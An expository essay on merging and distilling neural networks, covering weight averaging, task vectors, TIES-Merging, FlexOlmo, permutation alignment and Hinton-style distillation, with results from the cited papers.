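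A more selective average, called a "greedy soup", did better, scoring 81.03%. The researchers ranked the models by their accuracy on images not used in training, then added them to the average one at a time, keeping each only if the average's accuracy didn't fall. Running all 72 networks and averaging their outputs scored 81.19% but took 72 times as much computation. With a much larger image model, a greedy soup raised accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94%, a record at the time.

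As with copies trained on similar slices of the web, dilution does little harm here, and averaging removes some of the random differences between runs. This probably also explains why averaging all 72 models helped more with unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as sketches. On five collections of such pictures, the averaged model scored 51.45%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model. However, none of these models had been trained on material that the others lacked.

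### Adding different skills

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced task vectors and used them to combine skills. They fine-tuned copies of CLIP on eight tasks, including recognizing cars, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of land in satellite images. They then added the task vectors, choosing the scaling factor λ by testing on examples kept out of training. Models combining two tasks kept an average of 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy, and the best model combining all eight kept 91.2%.

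Interference was mild because the task vectors were nearly at right angles, meaning that changes useful for one task had little in common with those for another. The main exceptions were similar tasks, such as the two digit-reading tasks.

Subtracting a task vector removes a skill. When Ilharco and colleagues separately subtracted each of the eight vectors from a large version of CLIP, average accuracy on the corresponding task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Applying a random vector of the same size lowered average accuracy on the tasks only to 60.9%. So a task vector is quite specific to its task, and adding or subtracting it can give another copy of the model that skill or remove it.

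The researchers also searched a public website for fine-tuned versions of a language model and found 427 that they could combine with their own. Adding the most helpful task vector for each of four language tests raised the average score only from 78.1 to 78.6, which suggests that most of the 427 models' skills were of little use for these tests.

### Trimming and voting

In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the interference. They found that a specialist performs about as well with only the largest 20% of the changes in its task vector and every other weight reset to its base value. The small changes do little for their own task, but including them in an average shrinks the large changes that other tasks need.

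The TIES method has three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by setting all but its largest changes to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and choose the sign of the total, plus or minus.
3. Average only the changes that have the chosen sign, ignoring the zeros.

The method scales the resulting merged task vector by λ and adds it to the base model. In the café, with no trimming and λ at 1, the method gives exactly the right answer. Only one copy changed the coffee price, so that price keeps its full $2 rise, and the same goes for buns. Both copies raised the cover charge by $1, so the average change is also $1. The method does less well when specialists disagree. If coffee bills had a $1 charge and bun bills a 50-cent discount, the method would choose the positive sign and add $1 to every bill, making every bun bill $1.50 too high.

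Yadav and colleagues tested the method on the same eight image tasks. These are the average accuracies for a small and a large version of CLIP, with the base model's scores taken from Ilharco and colleagues:

| Model | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| Average of eight specialists | 65.8% | 79.6% |
| Sum of task vectors, with λ tuned | 70.1% | 84.5% |
| TIES | 73.6% | 86.0% |
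| One model trained on all eight tasks | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| Eight separate specialists | 90.5% | 94.2% |

The plain average keeps an eighth of each task vector, but it keeps 41% of the specialists' improvement over the base model in the small version and 50% in the large one. The improvement therefore shrinks less than the task vector does. One likely reason is that a classifier is correct whenever the right answer gets the highest score, and a small change in the weights is often enough for that. TIES keeps 60% of the improvement in the small version and 72% in the large one, while training one model on all the tasks achieves 96% and 98%.

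Every merging method got worse as the number of tasks rose. With two language tasks, plain averaging lost about 10% of the specialists' performance, while TIES and the scaled sum lost almost nothing. On seven tasks with a larger language model, separate specialists scored an average of 88.8%, joint training 88.1%, TIES 76.9% and plain averaging 59.6%.

To find the source of the remaining loss, the researchers used TIES to merge specialists in eleven language tasks, each with a small set of added weights. The merged model scored 66.4%. They then trained one model on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its weight changes in place of the vote. The score rose to 72.0%, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1% and slightly above the specialists' 71.4%. Most of the loss therefore came from choosing the wrong direction for some of the weights. The right directions depend on how the tasks interact,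 which no specialist learns from its own data.

### Larger models and stronger starting points

In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) repeated such tests with versions of Google's PaLM-2 language model that had from 1 billion to 64 billion weights. They merged two, four, six or eight specialists at a time, with skills such as summarizing, answering questions and detecting paraphrases. Half the specialists began from the ordinary pretrained model and the rest from an instruction-tuned version, which had been trained to follow instructions on many other tasks.

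These are the scores for a plain average of all eight specialists and for one model trained on all eight kinds of task. A score of 100% matches the specialists.

| Weights | Ordinary base, merged | Ordinary base, joint training | Instruction-tuned base, merged | Instruction-tuned base, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 26% | 87% | 83% | 96% |
| 8 billion | 32% | 106% | 85% | 96% |
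| 24 billion | 27% | 120% | 77% | 98% |
| 64 billion | 67% | 96% | 93% | 99% |

The choice of base model made a large difference. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning separates the weights used for different tasks, so changes for one task interfere less with the others. A simpler explanation for part of the difference is that an instruction-tuned model can probably do much of each task before it specializes, and the scores count that existing ability as a success of merging. The 93% therefore overstates how much of the specialists' new learning survived.

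Larger models also merged better, though the improvement was less steady than the paper's summary suggests. With the instruction-tuned base, plain averaging did worse at 24 billion weights than at one billion, although a scaled sum of task vectors scored 92% at 24 billion. At 64 billion, all four merging methods gave nearly the same result.

The most encouraging result for Hinton's argument comes from tasks that none of the specialists had been trained on. With the largest instruction-tuned model, merging two specialists brought no improvement over the base model on these tasks, but merging eight brought a 9% improvement, compared with 5% from joint training. At 24 billion weights, the best merge only equalled joint training, at 18%. Merging therefore seems to have given the largest model some general ability that it would not have learned as well from the pooled data.

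A later study, *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), merged specialists in nine subjects. With all nine merged, the average loss was 0.739 for a model with half a billion weights and 0.430 for one with 32 billion. Larger models predict text better even without merging, so this difference alone is weak evidence that they are easier to merge. The larger models also needed fewer specialists to get close to their lowest loss, which is stronger evidence. Most of the benefit came from the first few specialists.

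### Merging in released models

Developers have used merging in several released models. In their 2024 study, Yadav and colleagues name Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2, whose developers combined versions from different training stages, settings or mixtures of data. This is closer to a model soup than to merging specialists that each learned a different subject.

The AI company Cohere merged specialists to make Command A, a model with 111 billion weights that it sells to businesses. According to its technical report, *Command A* (2025), separate teams trained the specialists in areas such as coding, mathematics, safety and languages. Cohere merged them twice, once after they had learned from example answers and again after they had learned which of two answers people or automatic checks preferred.

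Cohere merged its specialists with a weighted average and chose each one's share by trial and error. More complicated methods, including task vectors, brought no significant improvement. Giving a specialist a larger share usually improved the merged model in that specialist's subject. But the shares have to add up to one, so the others got less, and it was hard to predict which skills would suffer. Merging took little time, but testing each candidate took a lot of resources because the company tracked about 500 measures of performance.

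Cohere made its specialists more alike by starting them all from a model that already followed general instructions and training each on a small amount of material from the other subjects. Even small differences in how the specialists formatted their answers could make them conflict when merged. Cohere found that consistency between the specialists mattered more than the best possible performance from each. For mathematics, the strongest specialist was sometimes a worse choice for the merge than a weaker one.

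After merging, Cohere trained the combined model again to repair flaws and bring its answers closer to what people prefer. The final model scored 86.2% on a test of basic Python programming, compared with 87.0% for the coding specialist, and did slightly better than the specialist on a harder set of programming problems. On translating programs from COBOL, an old business language, into Python, it scored 55.7%, compared with 64.6% for the specialist. The final model kept most of the specialist's general coding ability and lost more of a rarer skill, but the extra training makes it impossible to tell how much of each difference came from merging.

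Command A is good evidence that a company can build a useful product by combining separately trained specialists. But its developers started the specialists from the same model, trained them on overlapping data, searched at length for the right proportions in which to combine them, and did more joint training at the end. Combining what the students in Hinton's analogy learn would require much the same steps.

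### How long the specialists train

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) studied how the training time of each specialist affects the merge. They trained Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion weights to specialize in mathematics, coding, following instructions, multilingual tasks and safety. They saved versions of each specialist at points from a quarter to five times the training time that was best for its own performance, then merged them with five different methods.

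Plain averaging got much worse when the specialists trained for too long. Methods such as TIES, which first discard part of each task vector, gave their best results with specialists trained well past their own peak. Kozodoi and colleagues compare this to a random forest, which averages many decision trees and works best when the individual trees are erratic in different ways. A developer therefore has to choose the specialists and the merging method together.

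Recent evidence is mixed on how well merging compares with joint training. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that merged models are competitive with jointly trained ones on instruction-following tests. I expect merging to do best on these tests because nearly all specialists have to follow instructions, so their training has a lot in common.

Results for less similar skills can be very uneven. *Data-Aware Model Merging in the Essential Subspace for Multi-Task Knowledge Aggregation* (2026) reports that eight language specialists merged by adding their task vectors scored 58.5 on average, with scores ranging from 6.7 to 83.9 across tasks. Randomly dropping part of each task vector before adding them gave a score of zero on the weakest task. The paper's own method did better than earlier ones on image tasks, and its lead grew with the number of tasks,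 so better merging rules can recover some of the performance lost with simple addition.

None of these experiments came close to merging models trained on a thousand different courses. In the tests that varied the number of specialists, merging even eight usually gave lower performance on their own tasks than merging two.

### Keeping the specialists side by side

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoided dilution by keeping the specialists' new weights separate instead of averaging them. They started with a public model of seven billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. Each owner of a private dataset then added a new block of weights to every layer and trained only those blocks, for 50 billion tokens. The finished model contains all the owners' blocks, and a small component called a router selects which blocks process each token.

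The researchers compared this with other methods using public web text and three further datasets, covering mathematics, code and educational material:

| Model | Maths | Code | Average of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Maths specialist | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Code specialist | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
| Plain average of weights | 17.5 | 8.2 | 39.6 |
| FlexOlmo | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
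| One model trained on half the data, equal computation | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| One model trained on all the data, twice the computation | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

The plain average of four models kept only 22% of the maths specialist's improvement. Averaging four models shrinks each task vector to a quarter of its size, so the loss was close to the three quarters that simple arithmetic suggests. The image specialists had kept far more of their improvement, even in an average of eight. Shi and colleagues think their specialists had moved too far apart while training on completely different data, which fits the finding that long separate training harms plain averages.

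FlexOlmo kept all of the improvement in maths and most of the improvement in code. It beat the jointly trained model that used the same amount of computation, but not the one that used all the data. With seven private datasets instead of three, it scored 48.5 in maths, compared with the maths specialist's 53.1, and wrote news better than the news specialist. Specialists trained without the fixed public model as an anchor scored only 19.3 in maths once combined, so the anchor was essential.

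The messages here are also unusually small relative to the training text. The model with eight sets of blocks has 37 billion weights, so each added specialist accounts for about 4.3 billion, or 69 billion bits at 16 bits per weight. If each of the 50 billion training tokens carries about 3.3 bits of new information, the text contains 165 billion bits, more than twice the size of the message. A gradient is usually far larger than the text used to compute it, but a specialist's weights are sent only once, after a long training run.

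The new blocks cannot contain all of the training text, however. At Morris and colleagues' estimate of 3.6 bits per weight, they could memorize about 15 billion bits, less than a tenth of the information in the text. In a test on 10,000 of the maths documents, the researchers could recover only 0.7% from the combined model, compared with 0.1% from a public model that had never processed them. The receiving model mostly gains skill at mathematics rather than a copy of the documents.

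Keeping specialists side by side makes the model larger with each one added. A thousand specialists of this size would add about 4.3 trillion weights. The model could still answer with a reasonable amount of computation, because performance on a broad test of knowledge stopped improving once four blocks were active at a time. But the router would have to pick the right few from a thousand, and Shi and colleagues tested it with only eight.

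## Networks that began from different weights

The specialists that merge well all start as copies of one trained model. When two networks start from different weights, plain averaging usually fails even if both have learned the same task, as McMahan and colleagues found with their digit classifiers. It fails because a network can store the same knowledge in many different arrangements of weights.

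### One function in many arrangements

So far, the café network has linked each item directly to the bill. Larger networks have hidden units between their inputs and outputs. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, usually applies a simple rule such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes on the result.

Suppose network A has two hidden units. The first counts coffees and has an output weight of 3, and the second counts buns and has an output weight of 4. Network B has learned the same prices, but its units are in the opposite order.

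| Network | Unit 1 | Output weight | Unit 2 | Output weight | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coffees | 3 | buns | 4 | 3 × coffees + 4 × buns |
| B | buns | 4 | coffees | 3 | 3 × coffees + 4 × buns |
| Average | half of all items | 3.5 | half of all items | 3.5 | 3.5 × all items |

The two networks agree on every bill, but their average charges $3.50 for anything and can't tell a coffee from a bun.

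Three units have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equivalent orderings, and n units have n!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n. For ten units, that is about 3.6 million. The total for a network with several layers is the product of the numbers for each layer. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) give the total as 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three layers of 512 units.

A network's final ordering of units depends on chance, including its random starting weights, so two networks with different starting weights almost certainly have different orderings. If two copies start from the same weights, a unit that happens to respond slightly more to coffees does so in both, and training is likely to give it the same role in each.

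### How soon copies can separate

Researchers measure the damage from averaging by mixing two networks' weights in every proportion. If λ is network B's share of the mixture and L is the loss, the loss barrier is

barrier = max over λ of [L((1 − λ)w_A + λw_B) − (1 − λ)L(w_A) − λL(w_B)]

where λ runs from 0 to 1. In the café, A and B both have zero error. Their average is $1 off on a receipt for two coffees and $1 off on a receipt for two buns, so its squared error is 1. No other mixture does worse, so the barrier is 1. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the networks linearly mode connected, and averaging them does no harm.

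In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied how long a network has to train before copies of it can train separately and still be averaged. They trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies, and trained each to the end on the same pictures in a different random order. They counted the copies as connected if the classification error rose by less than two percentage points at every point on the line between their weights.

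| Network | Pictures | Training before the copies could separate |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Starting from the same random weights was enough only for the smallest network. When copies of the other networks separated at the start of training, some mixtures of their weights did no better than guessing. Frankle and colleagues repeated the test on VGG-16 and ResNet-20 with a full-length training run after each separation. The results barely changed, so having less time to drift apart doesn't explain why copies that separated later mixed better.

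Developers fine-tune a language model only after its main training, probably long after this early stage. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* calls a shared pretrained start the "single most important factor" in connecting such models, and says that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. The percentages in the table may be too low for copies that learn different subjects, because Frankle's copies all trained on the same pictures.

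### Matching the units

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that the barrier between separately trained networks would probably disappear if their units were in matching order. The conjecture applies to sufficiently wide networks (those with many units per layer) trained on the same task by ordinary gradient descent. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to disprove, because nobody can check every ordering.

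Ainsworth and colleagues developed weight matching, a fast way to look for a good ordering of B's units. To compare a unit in A with a unit in B, the program multiplies their corresponding weights, both incoming and outgoing, and adds up the products to get a score. It then pairs the units to make the total score as high as possible. In the café example, leaving B's units in their original order scores 12 + 12 = 24, while swapping them scores 10 + 17 = 27. The program therefore swaps them, and the averaged network computes the right prices.

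In a deeper network, the best order for the units in one layer depends on the order of the units in the layers next to it. Finding the best order for all the layers at once is intractable, so the program improves one layer at a time and repeats until nothing changes. This takes between a few seconds and a few minutes and needs no training data.

Weight matching removed the barrier for networks trained on handwritten digits. On ImageNet it cut the barrier by 67%. On CIFAR-10 it removed the barrier for ResNets, but only if they were much wider than the standard version. One likely reason width helps is that a wide layer has several units for each feature, so a unit in one network is more likely to have a close counterpart in the other. But more width may not always help. *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, a theoretical study of two-layer networks, finds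 that the barrier after reordering falls, rises and falls again as the networks get wider.

Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of good solutions that no reordering could connect. Gradient descent didn't produce this pair, so it doesn't contradict the conjecture. But its existence means that the conjecture, if true, depends on the training method as well as the network's design.

### Signals that fade when averaged

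Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found a second problem, which remains after the units are in the best available order. Matched units are similar but not identical. In the networks they studied, the signals from two matched units typically had a correlation of only about 0.4. When one averages two signals, the parts that differ tend to cancel, so the average varies less than either original. If X₁ and X₂ are the signals, with equal variance and correlation ρ, then

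Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = (1 + ρ)/2 × Var(X₁)

With ρ at 0.4, the average has 70% of the original variance. This calculation is exact only for the first layer, but Jordan and colleagues expected the variance to keep shrinking with depth. If every layer lost 30% of the remaining variance, less than 3% would be left after ten layers. In their measurements, the variance had fallen by more than a factor of ten by the last layers of two large image networks, and a network in this state gives nearly the same answer for every picture.

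The remedy is to rescale the signals. The researchers ran about 5,000 training examples through the averaged network and adjusted each unit's output so that its mean and standard deviation matched the average of those in the two original networks. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the averaged network's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, compared with 95.5% for the originals. For a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from below 1% to 56.5%, still 20 percentage points below the originals. Doubling that network's width reduced the gap to 13 points.

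The finding also explained why *Git Re-Basin* had succeeded with ResNets where an earlier, more flexible matching method had failed. Ainsworth and colleagues had replaced the usual batch normalization, which applies a fixed scaling once training is over, with layer normalization, which rescales the signals for every new input. Jordan and colleagues compared the two in networks eight times the standard width. Before repair, the averaged network scored 90.3% with layer normalization and 32.3% with batch normalization. After repair, it scored 93.2% with layer normalization and 94.4% with batch normalization.

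These results support the conjecture only in part, because rescaling goes beyond putting the units in a different order.

### Aligning transformers

Chatbots use a design called the transformer, which has many more equivalent arrangements of its weights than these image networks. A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer, and every layer reads the list and adds to it. If an engineer rotates the axes of this list and adjusts every layer's weights to compensate, nearly all the weights change but the outputs stay the same.

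Attention, the part of each layer that determines how much one token draws on another, allows another kind of freedom. It multiplies numbers called queries by numbers called keys, so doubling all the queries and halving all the keys makes no difference to the products. If two networks differ only in this way, averaging their weights still changes the products. For example, a query of 2 and a key of 3 give 6, as do a query of 4 and a key of 1.5, but the averages, 3 and 2.25, give 6.75.

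Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, took these freedoms into account. They began with a version of weight matching that included rotations. They then improved the result by gradient descent, repeatedly mixing the two networks, measuring the mixture's loss on training examples, and adjusting the rotation and the order of the units to reduce it. Every adjustment left each network's outputs, and so its knowledge, unchanged.

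For small image transformers trained on CIFAR-10, the barrier was 1.69 with plain averaging, 0.36 after weight matching and zero after this learned matching. For small language models trained on books, the three figures were 4.35, 1.57 and 0.41.

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, extended the method to much larger models. They included more of the freedoms inside attention and adjusted both networks instead of holding one fixed. In principle, adjusting one is enough, because any pair of adjustments is equivalent to a single adjustment of one network. In practice, gradient descent found better solutions when it could move both. These are some of the barriers they measured, with Pythia being a family of open language models:

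| Model | Plain averaging | Weight matching | Learned matching | Li and Shen's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large image transformer | 6.47 | 6.48 | 1.23 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion weights | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.42 | 0.23 |

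Weight matching, which had worked in seconds on small image networks, was almost useless here. Li and Shen's method removed 95% of the barrier for the billion-weight model, but the remaining 0.23 still makes the worst mixture's perplexity about 26% higher than the originals'.

Size alone doesn't determine how well two models align. The barrier stayed low for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model of about the same size. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, starting weights and course of training all matter.

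### Networks that know different things

A barrier of zero means that averaging does no harm, not that either network has learned anything from the other. In most of these experiments, the two networks had learned the same task. Testing whether alignment lets separately started networks pool their knowledge requires training them on different data.

Ainsworth and colleagues tried this with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. One network trained on 80% of the pictures from half the classes and 20% of those from the other half, and the second trained on the rest. After weight matching, the best mixture had a lower loss on the full test set than either network, but it was no more accurate. A network trained on all the pictures did better, as did running both networks and combining their outputs. Jordan and colleagues repeated the experiment with rescaling and reduced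 the best mixture's loss from 1.73 to 1.30, partly because they used a better type of network.

These networks had some pictures of every class in common. With less overlap, pairing similar units can make the averaged network worse. Suppose networks A and B each have two units, one of which is unused. A's other unit counts coffees and has an output weight of 3, while B's counts buns and has an output weight of 4. Weight matching pairs these two working units because their output weights are both positive. The averaged unit then counts half of all items and has an output weight of 3.5, so the averaged network gives a price of $1.75 for either a coffee or a bun.

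It would be better to pair each working unit with the other network's unused unit. Adding the weights instead of averaging them then gives a network that outputs the correct prices, $3 for coffee and $4 for buns.

Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai use this idea in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026). Their program searches for an ordering in which each network's signals have as little effect as possible on the other's weights, so that both calculations can run side by side in a single network. Ito and other colleagues had shown in *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) that extremely wide networks have enough room to hardly interfere with each other even without reordering, but this took layers of 8,192 units, or an image network 16 times the standard width. With the 2026 method, merging two standard-width VGG-11 networks trained on the same pictures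 gave 87.1% accuracy, compared with an average of 86.7% for the originals and 80.4% for merging by weight matching.

The researchers then trained two wide ResNets on five classes of CIFAR-10 each, with no classes in common. Adding the reordered weights gave 83.3% accuracy on all ten classes, compared with 79.5% for running both networks and averaging their outputs. In every test of networks trained on different data, weight matching did worse than averaging without alignment.

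This is the best evidence so far that networks with different starting weights can pool different knowledge through their weights. But the test was easier than it sounds, because the merged network had only five outputs, each standing for one class from each network, so it never had to tell those two classes apart. The method also needs spare capacity, since both networks have to fit into the space of one, whereas FlexOlmo added new blocks of weights to keep its specialists separate. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models, which Ito and colleagues leave to future work.

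### What a shared start saves

Plain averaging therefore requires a shared start in practice, but alignment can often replace it when two networks have the same design. Alignment can take a small fraction of the time needed to train one network. Theus and colleagues aligned their image transformers in five passes through the training pictures, 3% of the 150 passes used to train each network. Aligning their language models took a quarter of a pass, 5% of the five passes used to train each one.

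The alignment also takes little data to describe. Specifying one ordering of 512 units takes log₂(512!), or about 3,900 bits, while the weights connecting two such layers take 4.2 million bits at 16 bits each. Describing a rotation of a transformer's list of 2,000 numbers takes about two million numbers, or 0.2% of the number of weights in a billion-weight model. Starting from the same weights therefore makes the message only slightly smaller. Its main benefit is avoiding the search for an alignment and the loss that remains if the search finds an imperfect one.

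Finding a suitable ordering is harder with more than two networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that existing evidence covers only pairs. An ordering that connects network B to network A may not connect it to network C, and a thousand networks form 499,500 pairs. The paper did find that barriers among three networks fell as the networks got wider. The copies Hinton describes avoid this problem because they all match from the beginning.

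Networks with different designs are harder still to combine, because many weights in one have no counterpart in the other. A difference in width is the easiest to deal with. Theus and colleagues connected two image transformers when one was twice as wide as the other, although the loss rose for mixtures close to the smaller network. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) proposes a simpler method for language models of different sizes, which is to enlarge the smaller model or cut down the larger one until their dimensions match, then average their weights. The method doesn't train the models further or try to align their knowledge, so weights in the same position may do unrelated jobs.

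Li and Shen's method requires two models to have compatible designs and dimensions and to split text into tokens the same way. Popular families of open models, such as Llama, Qwen and Mistral, differ in design and internal arrangement. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026) describes combining their weights directly as an ill-posed problem. Its method matches parts of the models that have similar functions, rather than individual weights by position, and filters out conflicting changes. The paper reports better results than earlier ways of merging models or combining their outputs, but the method has little in common with averaging.

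## Distillation between different models

Distillation avoids the problem of matching up weights, because the student network learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs, and networks with different weights can produce the same outputs. The teacher and student can therefore have different starting weights, sizes and architectures.

Hinton compares distillation to people talking and calls it very inefficient, though in 2021 he thought something similar might work quite well inside the brain. His criticism fits some kinds of distillation much better than others, because a teacher model can pass on anything from a single word to its exact score for every possible word.

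### Labels and probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They pointed out that the probabilities a network assigns to wrong answers contain a lot of what it has learned. A good image classifier assigns only a tiny probability to a photograph of a BMW being a garbage truck, but that is still many times the probability it assigns to a carrot, a difference that the label "BMW" leaves out.

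A classifier gives each possible answer a score, or logit, and turns the logits z into probabilities q with the formula

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose a teacher network sorts the café's photographs into coffee, tea and buns, and gives one picture of a coffee the logits 8, 4 and 0. The student could learn from any of these targets:

| Target | Coffee | Tea | Bun |
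|---|---|---|---|
| Bare label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 4 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

For the picture, the teacher gives tea 55 times the probability it gives a bun. At the normal temperature, both probabilities are so small that they hardly affect the student's training. Raising the temperature makes the difference large enough to learn from.

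The student uses the same temperature while it trains, and its error is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities p and its own:

C = −Σ pᵢ × log qᵢ

The gradient for each of the student's logits is then (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. If the student starts by assigning each answer a probability of 1/3, the bare label gives gradients of −0.67 for coffee and 0.33 for each of the others, so training lowers the logits for tea and buns equally. With the teacher's probabilities at T = 4, the differences qᵢ − pᵢ are −0.33 for coffee, 0.09 for tea and 0.24 for buns, so training lowers the logit for buns almost three times as much as the logit for tea.

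If the correct labels are available, it helps to use both targets:

loss = (1 − a) × T² × C(teacher) + a × C(label)

The loss term for the correct label uses a temperature of 1, and Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results by giving it considerably less weight than the term for the teacher's probabilities. The teacher's term is multiplied by T² because its gradients scale roughly as 1/T², where T is the temperature.

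At very high temperatures, the method is equivalent to making the student's logits match the teacher's, which Rich Caruana and his collaborators had done earlier. A student that is much too small to match the teacher fully does better at a moderate temperature, where training puts little weight on the answers to which the teacher assigns the lowest probabilities.

### Learning to read 3s without any 3s

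Hinton and colleagues first tried the method on handwritten digits. Their teacher network had two layers of 1,200 hidden units and made 67 errors on the 10,000 test pictures. A smaller network with 800 units per layer made 146 errors when it trained on the labels alone. When it also learned to match the teacher's probabilities at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, closing 91% of the gap between the two networks. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the smaller network had none of the usual protections against memorizing its training pictures when it trained on the labels alone.

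They then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. The student still got 877 of the 1,010 test 3s right. Most of the errors occurred because the bias that sets how readily the network answers "3" was much too low after training without any 3s. After the researchers raised this bias by 3.5, the student got 98.6% of the 3s right.

The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for pictures of other digits. A 2 with a curled tail might get a slightly higher probability of being a 3 than a 2 with a straight one, and thousands of such differences describe the shape of a 3 fairly well. Ordinary labels would have given the student no reason to answer "3". The researchers chose the size of the correction using the test pictures, which makes the final score slightly too favourable, but adjusting that one number can't teach a network to recognize a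 shape.

In McMahan and colleagues' work, the models on phones learned to recognize digits missing from their own data by averaging weights. Here the student learned only from the teacher's outputs, which took fewer bits to send than the teacher's weights would have. At 16 bits per number, ten logits for each of 60,000 pictures take 9.6 million bits, while the teacher's roughly 2.4 million weights take 38 million. The labels alone would take only about 200,000 bits.

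A larger experiment used ten speech recognizers, each with about 85 million weights, trained on the same 2,000 hours of English. The ten networks started from different random weights, so a plain average of their weights would probably have been useless. A single network classified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and averaging the outputs of all ten raised this to 61.1%. A single student trained on the averaged outputs reached 60.8%, which kept 86% of the improvement with a tenth of the computation needed to run all ten. Its word error rate was 10.7%, the same as for all ten together, compared with 10.9% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

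However, all ten recognizers were trained on the same recordings. The experiment therefore shows that distillation can combine networks that started from different initial weights, but it doesn't test whether this works for networks trained on different data.

### How many bits pass with each token

A language model's outputs are much longer than a digit classifier's, because it gives a logit to every token in its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each number takes 16 bits, a teacher can send its student three very different amounts:

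| What the teacher sends | Bits per token | Bits for a 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| The text it writes | up to 16.6 | up to 16,600 |
| The 20 likeliest tokens, with probabilities | about 650 | about 650,000 |
| All 100,000 logits | 1.6 million | 1.6 billion |

When a model writes text, it picks one token at random according to its probabilities and discards the rest. In the café example, a student that received only the teacher's picks would get "tea" about once in 55 tries. It would need about 5,500 picks for the same picture to estimate the probability of tea to within a tenth of its value, whereas one list of logits gives that probability exactly. A student language model can do better by combining evidence from many similar sentences, but it still learns from single picks.

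These figures are message sizes, and the full list of logits contains much less information than its length suggests. A transformer computes all its logits from a shorter list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, so a receiver that knew the last layer's weights could rebuild the logits from about 160,000 bits. The size of the teacher's weights also limits the total information. Full logits for ten million tokens would take 16 trillion bits, as much as the weights of a trillion-weight teacher. Beyond that point, sending the weights would take fewer bits.

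So distillation is a narrow channel only when it uses sampled text. Of the three channels, people have just that one. When a person says "coffee", the listener doesn't learn how close they came to saying "tea".

Any model can learn from another model's text, but to use its logits directly, a student needs the same vocabulary, or at least a way to match the two vocabularies. Logits are also harder to get. A developer can record them from its own models, but a company that sells access to a chatbot may provide only text.

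### Exchanging predictions between training runs

The best way to test whether distillation is slow is to compare it with gradient averaging on the same task. Anil, Pereyra and colleagues, including Hinton, made this comparison in *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018). They used codistillation, in which several networks train at the same time and each learns from the others' predictions as well as from the data.

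They first tested how far gradient averaging could scale by training a language model on web text with 32, 64, 128 and 256 graphics processors. Training took fewer steps as they added processors up to 128, but 256 gave no further improvement.

They then divided 256 processors into two groups of 128. Each group averaged gradients internally and trained its own network. After an initial period of ordinary training, each network also learned to match the other's predictions. The two groups reached the best error of the 128-processor run in half as many steps, then improved on it. Since they used twice as many processors, reaching that error took about the same total computation. Adding the second group therefore gave about the full speedup that could be expected from doubling the processors, at a point where averaging gradients across more processors no longer helped.

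The gain came largely from the difference in data. Codistillation was only slightly better than a single group when the researchers gave both groups the same text, but much better when the text was different. Two networks with different weights were therefore passing each other useful information about text that only one of them had processed, as Hinton's copies are supposed to do.

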